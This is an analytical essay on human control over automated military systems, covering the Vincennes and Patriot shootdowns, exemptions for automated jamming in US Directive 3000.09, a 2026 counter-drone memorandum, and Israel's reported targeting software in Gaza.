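Air defence is automated mainly because some attacks leave a person too little time to respond. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with supervised autonomous defences for bases and vehicles. Boulanin and Verbruggen, who count automatic air-defence systems more broadly, found them in at least 89 countries.

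Some defences leave no time for a veto either. Active protection systems shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, and at least one reportedly reacts in less than a millisecond. The crew can switch the system on or off but cannot judge individual shots.

It also helped that the machines were protecting their own crews from incoming objects. A state that refused automatic defence would mostly have endangered its own sailors and soldiers. This is a good argument for using the veto mode against a salvo of missiles, but a weaker one when most of the objects in the sky are friendly or civilian.

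### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served military aircraft. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported.

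In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the ship's data tapes to check the crew's recollections against what Aegis had recorded.

| | Aegis data at launch | The ship's report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
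| Transponder | Mode III, the civilian mode | Mode II, a military mode that Iranian F-14s used |
| Aircraft type | None | F-14 |

The airliner's "fighter" label came from operators, because Aegis could not identify aircraft types. As the plane left the coast, one operator followed standing procedure and marked it "unknown, assumed enemy". Another then picked up a military transponder signal and announced an F-14, and a third attached that tag to the track on the large shared screen.

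The military signal probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator left the device that queried transponders pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so he mistakenly matched the signal to the airliner. The design made this mistake easy because the device did not follow a selected track automatically.

The error about altitude is harder to explain. The captain received correct altitudes until the plane was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was convinced he was watching an attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the report on without looking at his own console. He testified that the data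 had meant nothing to him, because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable.

Cox (2018) offers another explanation in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history. Early in the flight, the airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131, and the computer gave the old number to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. Fogarty found no case of two aircraft sharing a number, but this does not rule out Cox's account, in which the number passed from one aircraft to the other. Fogarty's timeline lends that account some support, because it shows an operator briefly selecting track 4474 when it was 110 nautical miles away and moving at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the ship later reported for the airliner. If Cox is right, the system's handling of track numbers contributed to the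 error, although its measurements were correct.

The crew had little time. The captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the first detection, but he was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun for most of that time. According to Fogarty, he made the decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first became aware of the threat. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the captain really had less than a minute to decide. The first false report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision.

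The crew still had information they could check. Any operator who selected the track could read its altitude, although the captain's large screen could not display it. One officer stood up and said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. Cox writes that a sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule and missed it, partly because the plane was late and the room was dark. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly judged that the plane was an airliner but did not say so, because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

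The admiral in charge of the task force also approved the shot, after telling the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link and relied on what the Vincennes told him, so his approval was not based on independent information. The false account also reached Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared the Pentagon's first statements that the plane was diving outside its air corridor with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing inside it.

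Fogarty blamed stress, fixation on the task and the unconscious distortion of data, and held that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a battle. He found no culpable conduct and recommended no discipline. Crist gave the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense withdrew. Fogarty also wrote that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. This assessment is a little generous to the design, since he also recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screen and studying how to make the transponder device follow its target.

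The Vincennes crew had sound data but believed something else and chose to fire, so the case does not show a machine deciding to kill. Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that human supervision guarantees nothing if the crew lacks training or the interface is too complex for an emergency. However, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the false altitude was decisive. He argued that the captain would have had to treat an "assumed hostile" contact as he would an F-14. If so, the decision depended largely on a default label under which the aircraft was presumed hostile until shown to be harmless.

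### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot's failures in the invasion of Iraq were closer to machine error. On the night of 22 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait wrongly identified a returning British Tornado as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile and shot it down, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so the battery's crew believed they were the target. The Tornado's two airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

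Patriot's criteria for classifying such missiles were too broad. The minister Ivor Caplin (2004) listed them among the contributory factors when he presented the Royal Air Force inquiry to Parliament, along with the failure of the Tornado's IFF and rules of engagement that did too little to protect friendly aircraft. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's crew had no warning of the IFF fault because the equipment appeared to be working.

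FlightGlobal also writes that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which seems to mean that it was cut off from the wider network, not that the launcher fired without its crew. A newspaper report reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2004) describes an inexperienced crew without direct communications who made a "split-second decision". They could see how the software had classified the track and that no friendly reply came back, but they had no easy way to ask anyone else. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within existing rules and without negligence.

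A second shootdown in April killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. This time, the system classified a friendly F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. There is little public evidence about what the crew did. The AI Incident Database's page for The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) lists the case under a heading in which the pilot dies "upon approval to fire". This suggests that a person approved the shot, but it does not show how long that person had or what was on the screen.

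The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined both cases. It blamed an IFF system that had already performed poorly in training, weak links between Patriot and other air defences, and Patriot's "largely automatic" operating protocol, along with army training that taught operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

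The same level of trust can therefore be sensible in one war and dangerous in another. Suppose the software recognises every missile and mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. In the first war, with 41,000 sorties and nine missiles, it would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would concern friendly aircraft. With the same number of sorties and 900 missiles, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. An operator who approved every alarm would do quite well in the second war but would kill several friendly crews in the first.

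The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because no ballistic missile it engaged caused damage or casualties. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

### Accepting and rejecting a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) calls it one of the best documented biases of its kind and, citing a 2010 research review, says it grows under pressure and stress. The Patriot cases fit this description, although a crew that believes a missile is seconds away may approve the shot out of fear as much as trust.

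The opposite error also occurs. In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Some had advice from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests a short introduction to a system could make a novice's judgement worse. But the participants were members of the public in no danger, so the experiment does not show how often a trained crew would accept a false alarm.

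The Vincennes was mostly a case of people rejecting a machine's advice, or at least ignoring its data. The adviser trusted his colleagues over what his console showed. The closest thing to automation bias that day was on the Sides, whose captain kept a correct judgement to himself because he deferred to the Vincennes's better system. Requiring a human to approve the shot does not by itself address either problem.

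### Whether practice lowered the standard

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international relations, argued in 2021 that air defence has lowered the standard of human control that states accept, without any government having to propose a lower one. On their account, armed forces automated one function after another until the operator was left to supervise and to approve or veto at the end. Because crews worked this way every day and governments treated it as normal, it came to define adequate control. Bode warned in a 2025 paper that a human in the loop can become "ornamental rather than meaningful". The 2021 argument applies directly to the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is undefined and so likely to take its meaning from what armed forces already do.

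Supporters of these systems reply that they are narrow and supervised, and that they fire at objects rather than people. Scharre and Horowitz argue that a definition of autonomous weapons that covers large numbers of existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong", because it does not capture what is new about future ones. On this view, automatic missile defence is an exception that everyone understands and sets no precedent for attacks on people.

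The 2003 cases weaken the claim that the systems are narrow. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. It was assigned to defend against ballistic missiles and allowed to protect itself from anti-radiation missiles. It still killed three airmen, because its software's categories were broader than its assigned role. The same cases show the limits of saying that a weapon is aimed at objects, since an aircraft has people in it however the software classifies it. Supervision is the strongest part of the reply, but it did not save the airmen, and against the fastest threats it means little more than switching the system on or off.

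Bode and Watts's argument is weaker if they mean that the lower standard spreads easily to other weapons. After the deaths in 2003, the Pentagon's advisers asked for more human control. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun designed to find and shoot people without human help. Prospective buyers asked for safeguards, and the manufacturer says that all its users now require an operator to approve each shot. Automatic air defences had been in use for decades, but these buyers still wanted more control over a weapon aimed at people.

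The precedent is more likely to spread through the argument that decisions must be made quickly. In air defence, the incoming missile limits how long a person can think. In an office that approves target nominations, the only time limit is usually the one commanders set when they decide how many files each officer must clear in a shift.

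## Automated jamming and cyber operations classed as non-lethal

Once switched on, an automated jammer can act against a particular radar without anyone's approval, whereas air-defence crews usually have to approve a launch or at least have the chance to stop it. US policy allows such jamming without senior review because it classes the effect as non-lethal.

### How an automated jammer works

A jammer transmits radio energy to stop a radar or radio from working properly. The simplest kind hides the radar's echoes in noise. Others record the radar's pulses and send back altered copies, so the screen shows aircraft in the wrong place or aircraft that do not exist.

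An automated jammer first measures the frequency of each signal it receives, the length of its pulses and the gaps between them, and compares these with a stored library of known transmitters. If the signal matches the guidance radar of a particular missile, for example, the software picks a response that engineers have paired with that radar. The jammer then checks the signal again in case the radar has changed frequency.

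A jammer that answers every radar pulse works too fast for a person to take part. A radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second leaves one millisecond between them, and the jammer has to respond within that gap. The operator can choose a mode and switch the jammer on or off.

People make many of the decisions beforehand, when they fill the library. The Department of Defense's *Electronic Warfare (EW) Policy* (2014) assigns the Pentagon's intelligence chief to oversee a reprogramming database built from observed signals. It also requires a record of the signatures of all American weapon systems. A wrong entry could affect every aircraft that carries the library.

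Combat aircraft have carried jammers with such libraries for decades, mostly to protect themselves from radar-guided missiles. Research has concentrated on signals that the library does not contain. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare in 2010, aimed at radio communications, and another called Adaptive Radar Countermeasures in 2012. Both were meant to produce software that could work out a response to an unfamiliar signal during the mission. In 2018 the US Navy hired Northrop Grumman to develop machine learning for the EA-18G Growler, its jamming aircraft, in a project called Reactive Electronic Attack Measures. Public sources do not make clear how much of this work is now in operational use. A jammer that learns might transmit something nobody has tested, because it is not limited to responses that people have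 prepared.

### The exemption for jammers and the exclusion of cyber tools

Under Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, an automated jammer is probably a fully autonomous weapon system. The electronic warfare policy refers to electronic attack "weapon systems", so a jammer likely counts as a weapon system. It also selects its own targets in the directive's sense when a crew lets it respond to any radar on the list in its library. The library lists types of radar, and choosing a type does not count as selecting a target under the directive.

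The jammer avoids senior review only because the directive exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. Tan considers the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself, arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Both systems look for a radar signal and act on it unaided, but the directive treats them differently because the Harpy destroys the transmitter, while the jammer only disrupts the radar.

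| How the machine silences a radar, with no approval for each target | Directive's rules on testing and human judgment | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A drone like the Harpy destroys it | Apply | Required, unless a defensive exemption fits |
| An automated jammer blinds it | Apply | Not required |
| An automated cyber tool disables it | Do not apply | Not required |

The Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013) officially defines non-lethal weapons as those "explicitly designed and primarily employed to incapacitate" people or materiel immediately, while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. Their effects should be reversible, which is usually judged by the time and effort the target needs to recover. The policy accepts some risk of death, and because the definition depends on design and main use, a weapon that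 occasionally kills can still be classed as non-lethal.

The same policy lists making lethal weapons more effective as one purpose of non-lethal weapons, and it permits using the two together where the law allows. The department therefore foresaw the combination of disabling and killing and approved it in a public document, so automating that combination is not evidence of evasion.

The exemption from senior review in Directive 3000.09 covers force used "in accordance with" the non-lethal weapons policy, but that policy excludes jamming. FAS's *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives* also says the policy does not apply to electronic warfare or cyber operations. On a strict reading, nobody can use a jammer in accordance with a policy that does not apply to it, so an automated jammer would need senior review.

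The Department of Defense almost certainly didn't intend this mismatch. In 2017 it amended the older directive to cite the 2013 policy, and kept "some forms of electronic attack" as its example of exempt force. The 2023 revision removed the example, but the only question in its flow chart is whether a weapon applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* reports that Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, described the changes as "clarifications and refinements". The mismatch still matters because reversibility is one of the best reasons for exempting jammers, and the policy that requires it doesn't cover jamming.

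Cyber capabilities differ because the directive has excluded them entirely since 2012. Horowitz told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a requirement "at this time". This explanation is partly reasonable, since rules written for missiles may suit software poorly. But some of the other policies are classified, so outsiders cannot check whether they contain an equivalent standard of human judgment.

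The boundary between jamming and cyber operations is also uncertain. A signal that enters a radar through its antenna and upsets its software could count as either, and the electronic warfare policy directs officials to integrate the two. The directive's testing rules apply if officials classify the signal as jamming, but not if they classify it as a cyber operation.

### The case for the exemption

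Jamming does not itself kill anyone, and a jammed radar, unlike a bombed one, normally works again once the jamming stops. Automated jamming also reacts faster than any human could. Requiring three senior officials to approve every new jammer twice would delay equipment that often protects aircrews from missiles. Mistakes are usually less harmful too. If the software misreads ten signals, ten radars may be unusable for some minutes, while ten such mistakes by an armed drone could destroy ten radars and kill their crews.

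The exemption also leaves some safeguards in place. The directive aims to make unintended engagements less likely, and blinding a civilian airport's radar by mistake would be such an engagement. The Department of Defense requires the services to test autonomous weapons, including jammers, for "unanticipated emergent behavior".

These arguments are strongest for a jammer that protects an aircraft from a missile already guided at it, and weaker for one sent to open a path through another country's air defences. In the second case, commanders can often choose when to begin, and what the jamming makes possible may directly cause deaths. The exemption applies equally to both uses because it depends only on the kind of force and target.

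### A strike that depends on jamming

Suppose a drone with an automated jammer is patrolling near the front. It picks up a signal, classifies the source as an air-defence radar and jams it without human approval. Software at headquarters detects the gap in radar coverage and recommends an air strike on a command post that the radar had protected. An officer approves the strike, and crewed aircraft fly through the gap and bomb the post, killing the people inside.

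The drone has enough fuel to jam for 20 more minutes, and the aircraft need 14 minutes to reach the post and leave again. The software takes two minutes to draft the plan. That leaves the officer 20 − 14 − 2 = 4 minutes. This limit depends on when the machine started jamming and on the radar recovering when it stops, and no commander set it. The jamming is easier to justify because its effect is reversible, but that also gives the officer less time to think.

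The officer decides whether to bomb the post but had no say in whether to jam the radar. The officer can refuse to bomb, but would lose an opportunity that may not return. Each part also has an acceptable classification. The jammer is an exempt weapon, the headquarters software is decision support, and the aircraft have pilots who attack a target that a person approved. No clause in the directive requires a review of all three together.

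Planning can remove much of the problem. If a commander decides on both the jamming and the strike in advance, as air forces do when they prepare a raid, a human chooses to open the gap and can take hours to decide. The four-minute decision arises when the jammer acts under a standing permission and someone else exploits the gap.

### Whether the jamming counts as an attack

Militaries class jamming as "electronic attack", but that label does not settle whether it is an attack in law. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Most states have ratified the protocol, but the United States has not. Lawyers generally judge violence by its results, since releasing poison gas is an attack even if nothing explodes. By that test, jamming a radar for 20 minutes would usually not count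 as an attack, because it injures nobody and breaks nothing.

Experts disagree about whether an operation that stops something from working without visibly damaging it counts as an attack. The *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study of cyber law by an international group of experts, treats a cyber operation as an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the experts counted a loss of function as damage if the repair required new physical parts. The ICRC goes further and considers any operation designed to disable a computer or network during an armed conflict an attack, whatever the means. Malware that shuts down a radar would probably qualify under the ICRC's definition. Temporary jamming is a less clear case, because lawyers have not traditionally regarded jamming radio or television broadcasts as an attack.

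So far, this section has considered the jamming by itself, but it may also be part of a larger attack. The manual's commentary discusses a cyber operation that disables a target's defences before aircraft bomb it. It treats the operation as part of the attack, much as pointing a laser at a building is part of bombing it with a laser-guided weapon. The same reasoning should apply to a jammer in a planned raid. It is harder to apply to the patrolling drone, because nobody had planned a strike when the jamming began. One could say that the jamming became part of the attack once the officer decided to rely on it. That seems sensible, but it would not cover the first minutes of jamming, before the officer made that decision.

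If the jamming is part of an attack, its planners must first verify that the radar is a military objective and weigh the expected harm to civilians, for example if an airport uses the same frequencies. If it is not, the protocol still requires "constant care" to spare civilians, as in any military operation, but that duty is less specific. The bombing is an attack either way, so the officer's obligations do not change.

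The law can therefore treat jamming as part of the strike it supports, while the Pentagon's exemption depends only on the jamming's effect on the radar.

### How an opponent may read it

In the first hours of the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft jammed and struck Iraqi radars to clear the way for bombers. A radar crew whose screen fills with noise therefore has good reason to fear that bombers are coming. The crew cannot tell whether a commander ordered the jamming or a machine started it automatically when it detected a signal stored in its library.

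The crew might respond by switching on reserve radars, which the jammer would detect and jam in turn. To the crew, this would look like a widening assault, even though no officer on the other side had decided to widen anything. The danger is greatest in a crisis before any fighting, when each government is trying to judge whether the other has decided to go to war.

This argument rests more on incentives than on recorded cases, and some evidence suggests that governments tolerate considerable interference. Jamming of satellite navigation has disrupted flights around the Baltic for years without setting off a war. The comparison is only partial, because jamming navigation does not blind an air-defence network. Commanders can also reduce the risk by keeping automatic modes off in peacetime, so that the human decision is whether to turn them on.

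### The 2026 memorandum on counter-drone systems

Automatic jamming is easiest to defend when the target is a drone, because nobody is on board. The Pentagon is also now working hardest to shorten reviews for counter-drone systems, which include both jammers and weapons that physically bring drones down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up their use. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that Hegseth used the memorandum to tell approval authorities to treat delay as an operational risk.

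The department's press release, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, sets out the main changes. Once a service has reviewed a system's safety for a given configuration and use, it may repeat the review only if a material change has brought a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable, officials should use interim or conditional approvals. The memorandum leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

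Not repeating an identical review is sensible, since a second set of tests on an unchanged jammer may reveal nothing new, but it is hard to decide what counts as unchanged. Suppose a base connects an approved jammer to an approved sensor, so that the sensor's alerts now switch the jammer on. Officials can review the connection if they regard it as a new configuration or a material change. If they look at the two devices separately, neither has changed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not undergo extensive legal review. This component-by-component classification is reasonable for a sensor that only informs a person, but less so for one that triggers a weapon.

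The memorandum also makes refusal more burdensome. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Hegseth issued a corrected version dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that this version instructs officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". It also drops a sentence that gave a deputy general counsel a role in coordinating a fielding review. The footnote describes this change as removing references to that lawyer's post, so it may be administrative and does not show that the department abolished such reviews.

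Permission to transmit is also becoming partly automatic. The memorandum supports Project Spectrum Strike, AI software that coordinates and authorises the government's use of radio frequencies, and directs the department to build counter-drone needs into it. A jammer that chooses its own targets could in future receive its frequencies from other software.

Task Force 401 might be well placed to examine combinations of systems. Vincent reports that it will keep technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for all reviews of counter-drone weapons, so its staff could see which systems a base has connected. But it was assigned to remove delays, and the published accounts mention no duty to assess what linked systems do together.

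The electronic warfare policy requires officials to check one kind of interaction between systems, which is whether American and allied equipment will interfere with each other's signals. That protects a radio from a friendly jammer, but it does not address whether a jammer has enabled a strike. In the command post example, the officer with four minutes may be the first person whose job includes considering the jamming and the bombing together.

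## Israel's targeting software in Gaza

In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used software to propose targets and, according to intelligence officers, to follow people to their homes. The officers who approved these targets usually did not face the deadline that an incoming missile sets for air-defence crews.

Most of the public detail comes from two investigations that +972 Magazine published with its sister outlet, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six intelligence officers who served in the war and had worked with targeting software. Both rely heavily on unnamed sources. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 also shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the +972 and Guardian reports do not independently confirm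 each other. Dawn reported that White House spokesman John Kirby said the United States had not verified the second investigation.

### What each program does

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes places to attack. In a statement of 2 November 2023, the IDF said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Great Reporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises a fuller explanation from June 2024, in which the Gospel combines intelligence and points analysts to objects that may be connected to armed groups. Under that explanation, analysts must then investigate each suggestion independently, and an authorised officer must approve it.

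The Gospel, which people usually describe as a program for buildings, is also linked to targeting people. The officers say it recommends private homes where suspected militants live, and the military credited it with identifying enemy combatants as well as equipment, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that a new AI-based targeting division produced 100 targets a day in the operation of May 2021. Before that, he said, the army had at times produced 50 a year for Gaza. His figures are for proposed targets, not strikes. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, thinks it much more likely that software finds patterns in the intelligence and people build the actual targets than that software produces them alone, because commanders would want several analysts to check each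 one.

The officers say Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known members and searched the rest of the population for the same characteristics. Anyone rated above a threshold became a potential target, much as in the fictional Airwars strike.

Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist interviewed in Netzpolitik.org's *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, identifies Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning. The training data consist of people labelled as militants and a much larger unlabelled group, with no set of confirmed civilians. The results therefore depend heavily on who is labelled a militant. A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists told +972 that the scientists had applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely,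 including to civil defence workers. If that is right, the program learned in part to recognise the communication patterns of rescue workers.

It is not clear which characteristics raise a person's Lavender score, and Human Rights Watch has cautioned that the program's exact inputs are not fully accessible. A 2021 book on "target machines" gives examples such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses, but it does not mention Lavender. GRIP (2025), a Belgian research institute, names the book's author as Yossi Sariel, a former commander of the intelligence unit 8200. Changing phones and addresses would be a poor sign of militancy in a war that has displaced most of the population.

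Where's Daddy? is one of several programs that follow people already on a list. It tracks thousands of them at once and alerts an officer when one enters his family home. The officer then marks the house for bombing.

The Israeli military uses software called Fire Factory to plan raids. Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023), published three months before the war, reports that the software uses data about military-approved targets to calculate munition loads, assign the targets to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. An IDF official said that people vet each target and raid plan.

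### How the programs connect

The output of one program can become the input of the next, but the evidence for these connections varies.

| Connection | What passes along it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender to Where's Daddy? | Names of suspected militants | Officers' accounts |
| Where's Daddy? to a targeting officer | An alert that a listed person is home | Officers' accounts |
| A target recommendation system to Fire Factory | Targets that people have approved | Israeli officials, through Bloomberg |
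| Lavender to the Gospel | Names of people whose homes the Gospel might propose | Inference |
| Where's Daddy? to Fire Factory | A house to include in a raid | Inference |

The best documented connection, from Lavender to Where's Daddy?, was partly manual, and a review of either program alone would have missed it. One source described copying and pasting from the lists the target system produced. Another said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank.

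The recommendation system in Bloomberg's report may well be the Gospel. Fire Factory's role in the strikes on Lavender's targets is less clear. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher interviewed alongside Rehak, says that Lavender's results pass into "coordination and timing systems" and then into attack schedules. This would fit Fire Factory but could also fit other software. The officers describe a standing rule of using unguided bombs on junior militants to save the expensive ones. The IDF replies that it chooses munitions to suit each target and that the clear majority are precision-guided.

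Another automated step estimated how many civilians were in each house, but according to +972, this software was inaccurate. The estimate matters as much as Lavender does, because officers rely on it when they apply a limit on civilian deaths.

### The reported numbers

| Figure | Reported value | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| People on Lavender's list | Up to 37,000 | Four officers |
| Wrong identifications | About 10% | Officers, describing an internal check |
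| Time spent on each target | About 20 seconds | A senior officer, "B." |
| Civilian deaths accepted per junior militant | Up to 15 or up to 20 | Two officers, who differ |

The figure of 37,000 is a peak, and is not a count of people killed or attacked. B. said that the number changed constantly with the threshold, and that a lower threshold brought in police officers and civil defence staff. The IDF denies that a kill list existed.

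Lavender's 10% error rate in identifying a person's affiliation comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred names by hand. Nobody outside the army has audited that result. If the sample had 300 names, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, or between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names among 37,000 people.

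Even this range assumes that the error rate stayed the same as the list grew, which is doubtful. If 90% of the 37,000 names were right, the list contained 33,300 militants, while Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad's members would raise the total, but the list would still have had to include nearly every militant in the territory. It seems more likely that the army was using a broader definition of a militant, or that the error rate was higher when the list was longest.

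The sample also measured only whether Lavender was right about a man's membership, not whether an attack would kill him or only other people. According to B., the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, brother or other man, and the army then bombed that man at home. In other cases, the target had left before the strike and nobody had checked.

Later reports have described the 20-second figure less precisely. B. estimated that he himself spent 20 seconds on a single check, confirming that the person was male. The expected harm to civilians still had to be examined after that. Later that month, +972 Magazine attributed the figure to "intelligence officers" in general. By 2026, Turkey's state broadcaster, TRT Haber, was giving it as the army's average in *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi*,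 a report whose headline calls the Israeli army genocidal.

The number of civilian deaths the army accepted also changed. B. recalled a limit of 15 in the first week, which fell to five and later rose again. The officers say the army accepted more than 100 on several occasions when the target was a senior commander. The American general Peter Gersten said that in the campaign against Islamic State the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15.

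### What the military denies

In its response to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict who might be one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The IDF also said it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike individually, which contradicts the officers' account of a fixed number of permitted civilian deaths.

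The requirement for an independent check is easier to reconcile with what the officers say, because the IDF is describing its directives and the officers are describing what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if the rule existed but commanders told people they did not have to follow it for junior militants. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers, likewise says that the IDF has procedural safeguards and promotes critical use of its systems, though this is evidence about the procedures more than about how officers applied them in October 2023. The article also concedes that software that cannot explain its output might hinder investigations.

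The denial that any software predicts membership is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, "Colonel Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science centre, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, which is prediction in the ordinary sense of the word. He said the army first used the system in May 2021 and that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. But +972 reports that the army developed Lavender for the war that began in 2023, so he may have been describing a predecessor or a different program.

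### Why none of them is an autonomous weapon

None of the four programs meets the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon, because none can apply force. They propose buildings, score people, report locations or draft plans, and aircrew or other forces carry out the attacks. +972 wrote that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza, and Wood and colleagues class the Gospel and Lavender as decision support.

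Under the American definition, which does not bind Israel, the chain was not autonomous even if the officers' account is entirely accurate, because an officer's approval still came between the software and the bomb. The officers say the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's judgement that a man was a militant as an order. If so, the software came close to selecting the target, and the person who listened for a male voice had little part in the choice.

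The strikes were therefore subject to the ordinary law of war and not to any special limit on autonomy. A Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times (2023) noted that no international or national regulation covered the technology. An attacker must verify a target and weigh the expected civilian harm, whatever software proposed the target. Woodcock and Rehak argue in a June 2026 paper that using Lavender as the army did leads to systematic violations. The IDF maintains that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets and that its legal policy did not change during the war.

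### Whether approval had become a formality

B. described himself as "a stamp of approval" with "zero added value". The officers say that for people Lavender marked as junior militants, the only required identity check was confirming that the person was male. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, since the armed wings have no female members. This check could not catch a wrongly flagged man, and the officers say nothing else would have caught him either. Their testimony supports the view that approval of whom to attack had become a formality.

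B.'s figures suggest that the number of targets did not force him to limit each check to 20 seconds. He said he checked dozens a day. At 20 seconds each, sixty checks take 20 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would have allowed eight minutes per check. Other duties may have filled his day, but the simpler explanation is that the protocol required only one quick check. The officers also say that their superiors did not require them to look at the raw intelligence. They are mainly describing an instruction, though automation bias may have made them more comfortable with it.

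This evidence applies to junior militants in the early part of the war. One source said that verifying the information was worth an officer's time when the target was a senior commander. The estimate of civilian deaths could also stop a strike on a junior militant, so human review still had some effect even where the identity check had little.

The officers disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. The army reportedly approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one source says that some weeks later the lists grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. Another, "E.", says the mass bombing took place only in the first week or two. If E. is right, much of it happened before the army approved automatic use of the lists, and Lavender's part in the deaths was smaller than +972 suggests.

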